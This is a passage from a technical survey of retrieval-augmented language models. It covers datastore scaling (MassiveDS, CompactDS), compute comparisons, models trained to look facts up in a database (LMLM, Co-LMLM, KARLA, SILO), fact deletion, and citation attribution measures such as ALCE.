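DeepMind and NVIDIA kept their trillion-token datastores private and used them only to measure perplexity. Shao and colleagues released theirs, MassiveDS, and tested it on question answering as well as perplexity. About 83% of its 1.44 trillion tokens are web pages. The rest includes 98 billion tokens of scientific papers, 53 billion of code, 32 billion of encyclopedia articles and 26 billion of books.

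Building a separate datastore for every size would have taken too much compute, so Shao and colleagues indexed the whole corpus once, retrieved 1,000 passages per question, and randomly discarded a fixed share of them. If they kept 10%, the top three remaining passages were the same ones that a search of a random tenth of the corpus would have returned. The method fails only if fewer than three passages remain, which happens less than 1% of the time even at the smallest size, 1% of the corpus.

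These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with three passages in its prompt:

| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia only | All of MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (perplexity) | 4.09 | 4.06 | 3.50 |
| Scientific papers (perplexity) | 7.18 | 7.08 | 6.57 |
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
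| MedQA, medical exam questions | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

Perplexity showed no sign of levelling off, even at the full corpus size. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer than 100 billion tokens to beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 without retrieval. The effect was stronger with Pythia. With 100 billion tokens to search, its 1-billion-parameter model matched the 12-billion-parameter one on both tests. Models apparently learn early in training to extract a short answer from a passage.

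MMLU scores also rose with the datastore, but the smaller Llama never overtook the larger one. On MedQA, only the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gained much. Shao and colleagues attribute these results to the reasoning these exams require and to a shortage of suitable text, since MassiveDS has just 6.5 billion tokens of biomedical articles. The second explanation has some support, because retrieving from books alone gave a slightly higher MedQA score (39.8) than retrieving from the whole collection.

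### Why indexing takes less compute than training

To process one token, a network performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight and takes about four more. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, and an embedding model with M parameters and R tokens of datastore text,

training = 6 × N × D

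indexing = 2 × M × R

Indexing takes less compute mainly because the embedding model can be much smaller than the language model:

| Job | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Training a 7-billion-parameter model | 42 billion |
| Training a 1-billion-parameter model | 6 billion |
| Embedding with Contriever (177 million parameters), as in MassiveDS | 0.35 billion |
| Embedding with an 8-billion-parameter model | 16 billion |

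Indexing about 119 tokens with Contriever takes as much compute as training a 7-billion-parameter model on one token. Embedding MassiveDS therefore takes as much compute as training that model on 12 billion tokens. A model of the same size in the open OLMo family was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so indexing MassiveDS would add 0.6% to its training compute.

Shao and colleagues compared models at equal total compute, using published, partly trained versions of Pythia and OLMo. Models with retrieval did better, except that Pythia stayed close to chance on MMLU and MedQA with or without retrieved passages.

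A large embedding model removes much of this advantage. Singh and colleagues used one with 8 billion parameters. Embedding the largest datastore took 12 times as much compute as pretraining their 30-million-parameter language model, and about a quarter as much as pretraining their 3-billion-parameter model.

Retrieval also increases the computation needed to answer each question. Three passages of 256 words add about 1,000 tokens to the prompt. If the question and answer total 100 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model processes 1,100 tokens, which takes about 15 trillion operations. A 13-billion-parameter model without retrieval processes only the 100 tokens, which takes 2.6 trillion. The larger model needs less computation until the question and answer exceed roughly 1,170 tokens. Singh and colleagues estimate that embedding the queries and reading the passages for a million questions adds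 about 2% to the pretraining compute of their larger models. At that rate, the added compute would equal that of pretraining after nearly 50 million questions, which a popular service would soon reach.

Searching takes very little arithmetic. Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, put one search of 22 million web documents at about 7 million operations, while their smallest language model, with 600 million parameters, needed 1.7 trillion to read the passages and write an answer. A larger datastore doesn't lengthen the prompt, so it barely changes the compute per question, but it does need more storage. MassiveDS has 12.4 terabytes of embeddings, and Lyu and colleagues report that an exact search takes minutes unless all the embeddings fit in memory.

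A comparison based on training compute therefore leaves out much of what a working system needs. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, argues that to show that a large datastore such as MassiveDS saves money overall, one must also account for storage, searching, reading the passages and the expected number of questions.

### Searching the text the model trained on

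A datastore can help even if it contains nothing new to the model. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, trained five models on a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens and then let them search the same collection. The smallest had 6.4 billion parameters and trained on 147 billion tokens. The largest had 77.8 billion parameters and trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, so some of the collection was repeated in its training.

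| Parameters | MMLU alone | MMLU with retrieval | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 |

To get the multiplier, Fang and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores without retrieval against pretraining compute, then read off how much compute a model without retrieval would need to match each score with retrieval. The smallest model used 5.6 × 10²¹ operations and scored 60.6% with retrieval. The curve reaches that score at 3.0 × 10²² operations, which is 5.3 times as many. The average multiplier is 4.9.

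They take the rise from 5.3 to 7.2 as a sign that retrieval works better with a better model. The rise may just be scatter, since the smallest model scored about two points below the fitted curve and the next one about two points above it. If the starting points also come from the curve, the multipliers are 7.8, 4.9, 4.3, 4.0 and 4.0. The average is still about five, but the early rise disappears. The multiplier for the largest model is the least certain in both calculations, because matching its score would take nearly three times more compute than any model in the study used.

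These multipliers don't include the computation needed to build the index. Fang and colleagues used an embedding model with 600 million parameters, so embedding the whole collection would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. That is a quarter of the operations used to pretrain the smallest model and 0.2% of those used to pretrain the largest.

New text wasn't the main reason for the smaller models' gain, although they had trained on only part of the collection. When Fang and colleagues limited the search to a random subset as large as each model's training text, MMLU scores were almost the same. Leaked questions weren't the main reason either. About 14% of MMLU's questions appear in the collection, but removing every document that shared 16 consecutive tokens with a question barely changed the scores.

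Emadi lists three things that retrieval can give a model: new information, easier access to information it has already seen, and extra computation while it processes the passages. Fang and colleagues' subset test points towards easier access. They also suspect extra computation, because retrieval helped as much as about six times the pretraining compute on science and mathematics questions but only 2.5 times on the humanities. One might expect the opposite if retrieval only supplied facts.

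### A scaling law with retrieval in it

Singh and colleagues trained models in six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. They built datastores of up to 20 billion tokens from the same source, some from text that the model had trained on and some from text held out of training. Each smaller datastore was a subset of the larger ones. They tested the models on nine question sets and fitted this law to each:

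L(N, D, R) = A × (N/10⁹)^(−α) + B × (D/10⁹)^(−β) + L₀ − C × (N/10⁹)^(−δ) × ((D/N)/10)^(−ζ) × log(1 + η × R/10⁹)

Here L is the perplexity of the correct answer, N the number of parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens and R the number of datastore tokens.

- The A term is the part of the perplexity that shrinks as the model grows, at a rate set by α.
- The B term does the same for pretraining text, with β as the rate.
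- L₀ is what would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text.
- Everything after the minus sign is the gain from retrieval, and C sets its overall size.
- δ controls how the gain depends on model size. If it is positive, smaller models gain more. On Natural Questions it is 0.60, so a 136-million-parameter model gains about 6.5 times as much as a 3-billion-parameter one with the same datastore and the same pretraining per parameter.
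- ζ does the same for pretraining tokens per parameter. On Natural Questions it is 0.26, so going from 10 tokens per parameter to 100 cuts the gain by about 45%.
- The logarithm describes the effect of datastore size, and η sets how soon the gain starts to build up. Once R is large, each doubling adds the same amount.

Both δ and ζ were positive on seven of the nine question sets. The law had an average error of 6.3% on results that Singh and colleagues had left out of the fit. A simpler law, in which retrieval helps every model equally, had an error of 7.0%, so including the interaction improved the predictions modestly. Predictions for the 30-million-parameter model were poor (33% error) when the fit used only the larger models.

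Most of the gain came from quite small datastores. With one datastore token per parameter, models got a median of 91% of the largest gain that Singh and colleagues saw at any datastore size. For a 1-billion-parameter model, that is a billion tokens, less than the text of Wikipedia.

They also worked out how many extra pretraining tokens would lower perplexity as much as one datastore token. On Natural Questions, it took 0.23 tokens for models trained on one token per parameter, 2.7 at ten and 13.6 at a hundred. Heavily trained models learn little from more text, so matching even a small gain from retrieval takes a lot of it. Retrieval also helps these models less, so one datastore token can match many pretraining tokens and still lower perplexity only slightly.

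A developer can use the same token for both training and the datastore, though this calculation assigns it to only one. Searching text the model has already trained on keeps 72% to 92% of the gain, and the remaining advantage of unseen text mostly vanished as Singh and colleagues increased pretraining. If the embedding model is small, it makes sense to index everything the language model trains on. Reserving text for search instead of using it in ordinary pretraining makes sense mainly when there isn't enough compute to train on it all.

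### Why small models gained in likelihood and large ones in accuracy

Singh and colleagues found that retrieval improved accuracy more for larger and more heavily trained models on all six multiple-choice tests, although it had improved the perplexity of the correct answer more for small models.

The two measures differ because perplexity depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while accuracy depends on whether that probability is higher than those of the other options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.01 and a wrong one 0.02. A passage on the topic raises these to 0.04 and 0.05. The loss on the correct answer falls by 2 bits, but the model still chooses the wrong option. A larger model starts at 0.30 and 0.35, and the passage changes these to 0.40 and 0.30. Its loss falls by only 0.4 bits, but its choice is now correct.

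Singh and colleagues' results fit this account. They also scored how the models divided probability among the options, regardless of which one they chose. The reversal already appeared in these scores on five of the six tests, so it comes from the competition between answers and not from the final step of picking one. Presumably a small model can identify what a passage is about, but is worse at identifying which option the passage supports.

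The choice of scale may also explain part of the pattern in perplexity. Emadi shows that converting scores to a different scale can change which model appears to gain more, even if every system keeps its rank. If retrieval lowers a small model's perplexity from 8 to 6.4 and a large model's from 3 to 2.1, the small model gains more in points but less in percent.

The accuracy gain from retrieval doesn't seem to keep growing far beyond 3 billion parameters. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the gain on MMLU shrank from 11.9 points for the smallest model to 5.5 for the largest. Lyu and colleagues measured a gain of 13 points on MMLU-Pro with an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7.6 points with a 70-billion-parameter one. The gain probably grows while models are still learning to use passages, and shrinks once they can answer most of the questions without help.

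### "No saturation" and "early saturation"

Shao and colleagues saw no levelling off, while Singh and colleagues saw most of the gain at one token per parameter. The two studies barely overlap in scale, since Singh and colleagues' largest datastore had 20 billion tokens and Shao and colleagues' smallest had 14 billion.

The same curve could also fit both descriptions. In Singh and colleagues' fits, η is a million, so the (natural) logarithm is already 13.8 for a datastore of a billion tokens. Each doubling adds 0.69, or 5%, which can look like saturation in experiments that stop at 20 billion tokens. Going from a billion tokens to the size of MassiveDS takes ten and a half doublings, which would add 53%. Shao and colleagues plotted datastore size on a logarithmic axis, where such steady gains appear as a straight line. The 53% is a rough illustration, because it extends the law to datastores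 70 times larger than those it was fitted to. η is also uncertain, because in every fit it reached the highest value that Singh and colleagues allowed.

The benefit of a larger datastore also depends on the metric. Shao and colleagues' clearest evidence against saturation is perplexity on running text, where a larger datastore contains more near-copies of the test text and more phrases in common with it. The gain shrank as they removed more of the overlapping passages, though some remained even when no passage shared more than eight consecutive words with the test text. A factual question needs only one passage with the answer, and on Natural Questions MassiveDS did no better than Wikipedia alone.

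Ning and colleagues divided 264 million web documents into 12 equal parts and added them to the corpus one at a time, always putting eight retrieved passages in the prompt. Of the Natural Questions that a model got wrong without retrieval, the first part let it answer 16% to 21%, depending on the model. The second part added another 3% to 4%, and beyond about five parts they could no longer distinguish the gains from noise. The share of questions whose passages contained the answer levelled off similarly. Before the gains levelled off, extra text could make up for a smaller model. A 4-billion-parameter model with two parts of the corpus scored 32.3% on Natural Questions, compared with 30.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model with one part.

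A curve can also flatten because the search stops finding the best passages. Singh and colleagues used one retriever with heavily compressed embeddings. Shao and colleagues compared each query with every uncompressed embedding, but their search of MassiveDS still returned some useless matches. For a question about when the Eagles last won the Super Bowl, the top-ranked result was a fragment that read "Eagles won the Super Bowl." A larger datastore has more such fragments, and removing passages of fewer than 13 words improved accuracy substantially.

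The best search method may also change with corpus size. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) reports tests on company documents, using the same 500 questions at every size. BM25 took the lead at about 10 million tokens and kept it at every larger size, while embedding search stayed behind.

### Smaller, selected datastores

If a large datastore fills up with useless passages, choosing the text carefully might work as well as adding more. Lyu and colleagues tested this with CompactDS, their datastore of 380 billion words. They filtered 894 billion words of web pages down to 172 billion, mostly with tools for choosing pretraining text, then added books, educational texts, scientific papers, mathematics, code and forum posts.

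CompactDS has about a third as much text as MassiveDS, and its compressed index needs 0.5 terabytes of memory, compared with 12.4 for MassiveDS. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored higher with CompactDS than with MassiveDS in three of MMLU's four subject groups, and lower in the humanities. *DS SERVE* (2026) describes software that searches CompactDS's two billion embeddings on a single machine in under a second.

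Adding more kinds of text helped, but less than improving the search. Across five exam-style benchmarks, the model averaged 48.3 without retrieval, 49.0 with Wikipedia, 51.6 with mathematics texts alone, and 52.2 with all the sources. Lyu and colleagues then used a stronger embedding model to re-sort the best 1,000 passages from the first search, which raised the average to 54.1.

In one test, Lyu and colleagues retrieved 100 passages per question and kept the three that most raised the probability of the correct answer. The 8-billion-parameter model's average on three of the benchmarks rose from 63.0, its best with the real search, to 71.2, compared with 70.1 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama without retrieval. No real system could select passages this way, because it requires knowing the answer, but the result shows how much a better retriever could improve scores with the same datastore.

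Text that is better for training isn't always better for retrieval. Fang and colleagues compared two web collections, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. Models trained on a trillion tokens of each scored 53.4 and 42.9 on MMLU, respectively. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama retrieved from the same collections, it scored 76.4 and 76.6.

Fang and colleagues also tested how much the choice of pages matters, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Wikipedia has the answers to more than 70% of them. The Llama model answered 59.1% correctly with a widely used copy of Wikipedia from June 2025, and 69.0% with the team's own copy from the same month, which kept more of the tables and information boxes. Adding the rest of their trillion-token collection raised accuracy to 73.7%. Adding only the non-Wikipedia pages cited as sources in SimpleQA instead raised it to 85.2%. Few of those pages were in Common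 Crawl, the public web archive that supplies most of the text in these collections.

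## Training models to leave facts in the corpus

A model trained with retrieval can still memorise facts. RETRO's loss covers every token of the training text, including names and dates that the retrieved passages supply, so storing them in the weights can still reduce the loss somewhat. REALM may also memorise facts that it could retrieve. This memorisation wastes parameters and means that correcting the corpus may not correct the model. Several groups have therefore changed the training so that storing retrievable facts in the weights does little to reduce the loss.

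### One sentence, from annotation to use

*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) introduces LMLMs, models that write database lookups in the middle of their text. A database entry consists of a name, a relation and a value. The paper's example sentence is "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769."

1. An annotation program inserts a lookup just before the date. The text becomes "Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769", with special markers in place of the brackets and arrow. The same fact goes into the database.
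2. In training, the model learns to predict the words of the sentence, the marker that opens the lookup and the query "Napoleon, Birth Date". The loss skips the value that the lookup returns.
3. In use, the model writes "Napoleon was born on", opens a lookup and writes the query. A search program finds the closest entry and inserts its value, and the model then writes the date.

The loss is the usual one with a switch for each token:

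L = − sum over t of mₜ × log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The switch mₜ is 0 for the returned value and the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for everything else. The date in the sentence itself still counts towards the loss, but the model can copy it from the lookup just before, so memorising the date would barely lower the loss.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, annotated sample passages used to train a smaller annotator model. GPT-4o could see each whole passage, so it sometimes inserted queries that could not be guessed from the preceding words. Zhao and colleagues therefore discarded the 10% of lookups that were hardest for another model to predict. The smaller model then annotated about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and extracted 54.6 million facts.

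That pass took more computation (5.5 × 10¹⁹ operations) than training a plain model with 382 million parameters (3.7 × 10¹⁹). The lookups also lengthened the training text, which raised the LMLM's training computation to 6.3 × 10¹⁹. Including annotation, the LMLM needed about three times as much computation as the plain model, and it took 2.2 times as long to write each token. Each corpus needs to be annotated only once, though, so the computation for annotation would matter less for a larger model.

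### Co-LMLM and KARLA

An LMLM can store only facts that fit its three-part format, and it has to write out every query. Feldman and colleagues remove both restrictions in Co-LMLM. Their annotator marks any short factual phrase, and another model writes a question that the phrase answers, such as "When was Napoleon born?" Training pulls the language model's internal state at the lookup marker towards its embedding of the matching question and away from the other questions in the batch. After training, the questions are no longer needed, and the state at the marker is used as the query. Forming it takes 2.2 milliseconds, compared with 28.6 for a version that writes its question in words.

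Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check 790 of the annotations, and 76% were entirely correct. In about 2%, the question gave away the answer or a fact from later in the document. Training on such questions can put facts back into the weights.

*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) instead starts from already trained models, the Qwen3 family with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and an existing knowledge base of facts in the same three-part format. One of the two knowledge bases it uses, YAGO, has 109 million facts. Each of YAGO's 99 usable relations becomes a single new token, so the model can't query a relation that doesn't exist. GPT-5 mini wrote about 37,000 training paragraphs around facts sampled from YAGO, with the queries included. The loss excludes the returned values, as in an LMLM. Qwen3 had already memorised many facts before this fine-tuning, which teaches it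 to consult the knowledge base but doesn't remove those facts from its weights.

### Static, dynamic and normalised perplexity

These models produce queries as well as text, so their perplexity depends on whether the loss on the queries is counted. Suppose a passage has ten tokens and a model without lookups has a total loss of 30 bits on them, for a perplexity of 2^(30/10) = 8. A model with lookups has a loss of 20 bits on the same tokens and another 6 bits on its queries. Its perplexity is 4 if only the passage is counted and 2^(26/10), or about 6.1, if the queries are included.

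Static perplexity gives the model the correct lookups from the annotated test text and counts only the loss on the original words. Dynamic perplexity also counts only the original words, but the model forms its own queries and has to use whatever the search returns. Normalised perplexity, which Crespin and colleagues call target-normalised, adds the loss on the queries and still divides by N, the number of tokens in the original passage:

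exp(− [sum of log p over the passage and the queries] ÷ N)

Dividing by the longer, annotated length would make the score look better than it is, because it would spread the loss over the extra tokens. None of these scores include the returned values.

| LMLM with 382 million parameters | Lookup results come from | Queries counted | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model of the same size | – | – | 7.7 |
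| Dynamic | A real search | No | 6.3 |
| Normalised | The annotated test text | Yes | 6.1 |
| Static | The annotated test text | No | 5.2 |

None of the three scores can be compared directly with the plain model's 7.7. In the static score, the model is given a value that the annotator took from the sentence being tested. The dynamic score is more realistic, but lookups still start where the annotator chose, which gives the model an unpenalised hint that a fact comes next. The normalised score penalises the hint and the query but not failed searches, which is probably why it is lower than the dynamic score.

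Co-LMLM's dynamic perplexity was 11.8 at 135 million parameters, compared with 14.4 for a plain model, and 10.5 at 360 million, compared with 14.0. Feldman and colleagues tested on Simple English Wikipedia because most of its facts are also in English Wikipedia, the source of the database. They also computed a stricter version of the measure, which uses real searches and counts the lookup marker, and the models ranked in the same order. The stricter version overstates the true perplexity because the model could have produced the same text with other lookups.

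KARLA's test was even easier because GPT-5 mini wrote the test passages from the knowledge base's own facts, so the right entry always existed. Averaged over four model sizes, KARLA's target-normalised perplexity on YAGO passages was 5.89, compared with 7.03 for models fine-tuned on the same text without queries.

### SILO and Knowledgeless Language Models

A developer can also keep whole documents out of the weights. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters only on public-domain and freely licensed text, to reduce the legal risk of training on copyrighted text. They put riskier text, such as news and recent books, in a datastore that the model searches as it predicts. The owner can remove any document from the datastore, and the model, unlike RETRO, has never trained on it.

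Freely licensed text is plentiful but concentrated in a few domains. The version that Min and colleagues used for their main tests was 59% code and 27% legal text, so their model's perplexity was poor on other kinds of writing until they added a datastore. Pythia, the comparison model, has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on mostly unlicensed text.

| Test text | SILO alone | With kNN-LM | With a passage in the prompt | Pythia |
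|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 15.6 | 13.1 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 9.1 |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight kinds | 19.0 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 11.3 |

Min and colleagues report that kNN-LM closed 90% of the gap with Pythia on average. It did much better than Pythia on news, emails and clinical notes, but remained much worse on books and Wikipedia. Each datastore also came from the same collection as its test text, which is about the most favourable setting for retrieval.

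kNN-LM did better than a passage in the prompt partly because it relies less on the language model. A model raised on code and court decisions has to interpret an unfamiliar passage before it can use it, whereas kNN-LM's neighbours vote on the next token directly. When Min and colleagues swapped in Pythia for one component at a time, replacing the part that predicts helped far more than replacing the part that makes the search vectors.

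In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) used a tagging program to replace the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with placeholders. Each placeholder stayed the same throughout a document, and the models never saw most of the real names. Without any supporting text, a model with 1.7 billion parameters correctly completed 3.7% of a set of factual statements, compared with 33.8% for an equivalent model trained on ordinary text. Part of the gap comes from the design, because the model answers in placeholders and a program can turn a placeholder back into a name only if the name was in the input.

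These models are also better at using retrieved passages. Given Wikipedia passages from a BM25 search, a model trained this way on 10 billion tokens answered 44.9% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 35.7% for its conventionally trained counterpart. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned both models on each benchmark. They left dates and numbers in the training text, and their tagger missed 10% to 13% of the names.

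### Factual precision

A trusted source supported 31.9% of the claims in biographies written by the 382-million-parameter LMLM, compared with 14.0% for its plain counterpart and 34.0% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On PopQA, the question set by Mallen and colleagues, the LMLM answered 50.8% of the questions about rare subjects and Llama 2 answered 29.2%.

Llama 2 had no database, so the more useful comparison is with a plain model that has passages in its prompt. Feldman and colleagues ran this test with models of 360 million parameters that had trained on the same web pages and Wikipedia articles:

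| Test | Plain | Plain, with four passages | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, with four passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 42.5 | 36.9 | 48.8 |
| PopQA, rare subjects | 18.9 | 33.9 | 50.6 | 51.8 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1.3 | 15.3 | 21.7 | 27.8 |
| T-REx, completing factual statements | 50.5 | 86.4 | 54.5 | 86.5 |

Co-LMLM beats ordinary retrieval on obscure facts but loses to it on TriviaQA and T-REx. On T-REx, it beats the plain model by only four points. Ordinary retrieval probably does so well on T-REx because the statements come from Wikipedia, which is also what it searches. Feldman and colleagues point out that Co-LMLM's score of 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified is about level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. But that benchmark is meant to measure what models recall from their weights, and Co-LMLM had a database that the others lacked.

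KARLA raised the smallest Qwen3 model's score on the rare PopQA questions from 16% to 79%. Putting the knowledge base's facts about the subject in the prompt raised it to 54%. On biographies, Crespin and colleagues' own scores put the prompt method slightly ahead at three of the four model sizes, although they write that KARLA beat it on both tests. KARLA also receives a short description of each entity it looks up, and some descriptions may contain the answer. Without them, its PopQA score at the smallest size fell to 56%.

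### General language ability

On five tests of everyday reasoning and language understanding, the 382-million-parameter LMLM averaged 37.8% and its plain counterpart 37.7%. Guessing would score 30.7%, so the scores had little room to fall and couldn't show much damage. Feldman and colleagues' larger training run is better evidence. When both models were trained on 90 billion tokens of web text, Co-LMLM averaged 55.1% and the plain model 55.0%. With training on Wikipedia alone, Co-LMLM averaged 40.6% and the plain model 41.8%.

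KARLA's smallest model predicted passages without queries worse than the same model fine-tuned on plain text did, with a perplexity of 11.17 compared with 8.79.

### Deleting facts

The standard deletion test is TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. A model is trained on all of them and must then forget 5%. It succeeds if a statistical test on those questions can't distinguish it from a model that never saw them (p > 0.05). A separate utility score measures how well it retains the rest.

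Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters in the LMLM style, put the authors in its database and deleted the entries for 5% of them. The model forgot those authors successfully (p = 0.31), and its utility was 0.55, compared with 0.60 for a model that never saw them. NPO, the best competing method that retrains the weights, also forgot successfully (p = 0.14) but cut utility to 0.45. Co-LMLM passed the same test, and neither it nor the LMLM-style model needed retraining to forget.

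TOFU suits these models, however, because its authors are fictional, so the model can't have learned about them elsewhere, and the researchers knew exactly which entries to delete. A real fact may be in several entries, in sentences the annotator missed, or in the weights. With its database turned off, the 382-million-parameter LMLM still completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements, against 52.0% for the plain model. Some of those completions were probably guesses from context, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

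Min and colleagues tested deletion on the Harry Potter novels. They measured SILO's perplexity on each book with the other six in the datastore, and again with all seven removed. Perplexity averaged 12.9 with the other books and 16.5 without them, close to the 17.4 of the model with no datastore. Deletion works here because SILO's weights were never trained on the novels. The legal question remains open because SILO can still copy from whatever remains in the datastore, and Min and colleagues say that using copyrighted text there may require permission.

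Crespin and colleagues also tried replacing facts instead of deleting them. They gave each of 400 entities the facts of another entity of the same type, so that Paris might have London's population and area. KARLA gave the new answer 96% of the time without further training. A model with the new facts in its prompt did so 87% of the time, and 78% of the time for the most popular entities, where its memory of the old facts was presumably strongest.

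### When the database has no entry

An LMLM that finds no close match receives the word "unknown" and has to continue from there, which it was never trained to do. A near match can be worse. In a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the model looked up the manager who had made him a regular player. The search returned "Japan national team", and the model wrote "Shinji Ono". When Zhao and colleagues inspected 50 lookups by hand, 64% matched exactly and 10% failed because the entry was missing. Most of the others failed because the statement gave too little context.

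Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of Co-LMLM's PopQA answers and found 45 errors. In 32 the search returned the wrong result, in 12 the model never looked up the right fact, and in only one the model misused a correct result. Asked who wrote *Rage*, it retrieved Bob Woodward, who wrote a book of that name, but the question meant Jonathan Kellerman's. The database's coverage also affected how well Co-LMLM predicted the text of web pages. It did poorly with a database built only from Wikipedia and much better with one that also covered web text.

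KARLA copes better with missing facts because 10% of its training queries return a failure signal, which teaches the model to answer from its weights instead. With the knowledge base empty, the smallest model scored 17.7% on PopQA, about the same as before fine-tuning. However, the model can also still produce facts that have been deleted from the knowledge base. An owner who needs reliable deletion would therefore prefer the LMLM, while one who mainly wants good answers would prefer KARLA.

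### Small models and short facts

The LMLM and Co-LMLM models have fewer than 400 million parameters, and the largest Knowledgeless model has 3 billion. Models that small store few facts, so a database can add a lot. An ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters and far more training text scored 45.1 on TriviaQA without a database, well above Co-LMLM's 36.9, but only 2.1 on SimpleQA Verified. Larger models would probably benefit mainly on rare facts. Whether they would also keep their reasoning ability if trained this way from the start is an open question. KARLA's results don't resolve it because its models had ordinary pretraining.

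The other limit is the kind of knowledge that can be moved out of the weights. Zhao and colleagues found that moving more facts out kept improving accuracy. In a model with 176 million parameters, the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 10.1% with no facts moved to 26.1% with half of them moved and 30.6% with all of them moved. But "all" covers only facts that fit a name, a relation and a value. Co-LMLM's phrases are less restricted, but a phrase still can't explain why a treaty failed or how a pump works.

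A model also needs some knowledge to ask a sensible question. Crespin and colleagues note that population is an obvious thing to look up for Paris, but that it is less obvious what to look up for 9-hydroxyrisperidone. Without the short entity descriptions, KARLA lost 13 to 23 points on PopQA, even though the knowledge base still held all the same values.

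## Attributing an output to its source

When an LMLM writes a date, a log can show which database entry the search returned, but not whether the model used it. The name "Shinji Ono" in the Ko Itakura biography, for instance, can't have come from the entry the search returned.

People who call a retrieved passage the source of an output may mean any of three things:

- The system retrieved the passage.
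- The passage supports the output, so a reader who trusts the passage has reason to believe the output.
- The passage caused the output, so without it the model would have been less likely to write the same thing.

A retrieved document may not support the model's output, and may not have caused it. Anyone can check support by comparing the two texts, but testing cause takes an experiment on the model. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on it. In their hypothetical example, a model says Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The citation looks the same whether the model got the answer from the document or already had it in its weights. Choosing a citation to fit an answer from memory is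 "post-rationalization".

A passage can cause an answer without supporting it. For example, a passage about Georgia's legislature led one system to answer that each US state has 56 senators.

### Testing support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a test, called Attributable to Identified Sources, for human judges to decide whether a source supports a statement. A statement s passes if an ordinary reader would agree with "According to P, s", where P is the source. In the paper's example, a Wikipedia paragraph says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released *Wonderwall Music* in November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes, even though the paragraph never gives his age.

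In conversation, a system might write "he was 25 years old", which is clear only in context. Judges therefore decide whether they can interpret a sentence in its context before comparing it with the source. Some cases are still debatable. If a source gives the lengths of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, a reader can work out that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, but only if they already know that these three films make up the trilogy. Judges do not check whether the source is right, so an accurate report of a false web page passes.

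Human judging is slow and hard to reproduce. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated it in a benchmark called ALCE, which asks systems to answer questions and cite numbered 100-word passages. A neural network trained to recognise entailment decides whether the passages support each statement. ALCE computes two scores for each answer:

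citation recall = statements that their cited passages, taken together, fully support ÷ all statements

citation precision = citations that contribute to a fully supported statement ÷ all citations

A citation does not contribute if its passage can't support the statement alone and the other cited passages are enough without it. Suppose a statement cites passages 2, 4 and 5, where 4 and 5 each support a different half of it and 2 adds nothing. Recall is 1, because the three passages together support the statement. Precision is 2/3, because removing 4 or 5 would leave half of the statement unsupported, but removing 2 would not. If the answer has a second statement whose only citation doesn't support it, recall falls to 1/2 and precision to 2/4.

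The automatic judgements agreed with human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. *ALiiCE* (2024) points out a flaw in the precision score. If one passage supports both claims in a sentence and another supports only one of them, ALCE marks the latter passage as irrelevant, though most readers would consider it a reasonable citation.

These are some of the 2023 results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions:

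| System | Correct answers found | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 5 passages | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4, 20 passages | 44.4 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| ChatGPT without passages, citations added afterwards | 38.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

In the last row, the model answered from its weights, and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers were nearly as good as with five passages, but only about a quarter of the statements had full support.

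### Support in research agents

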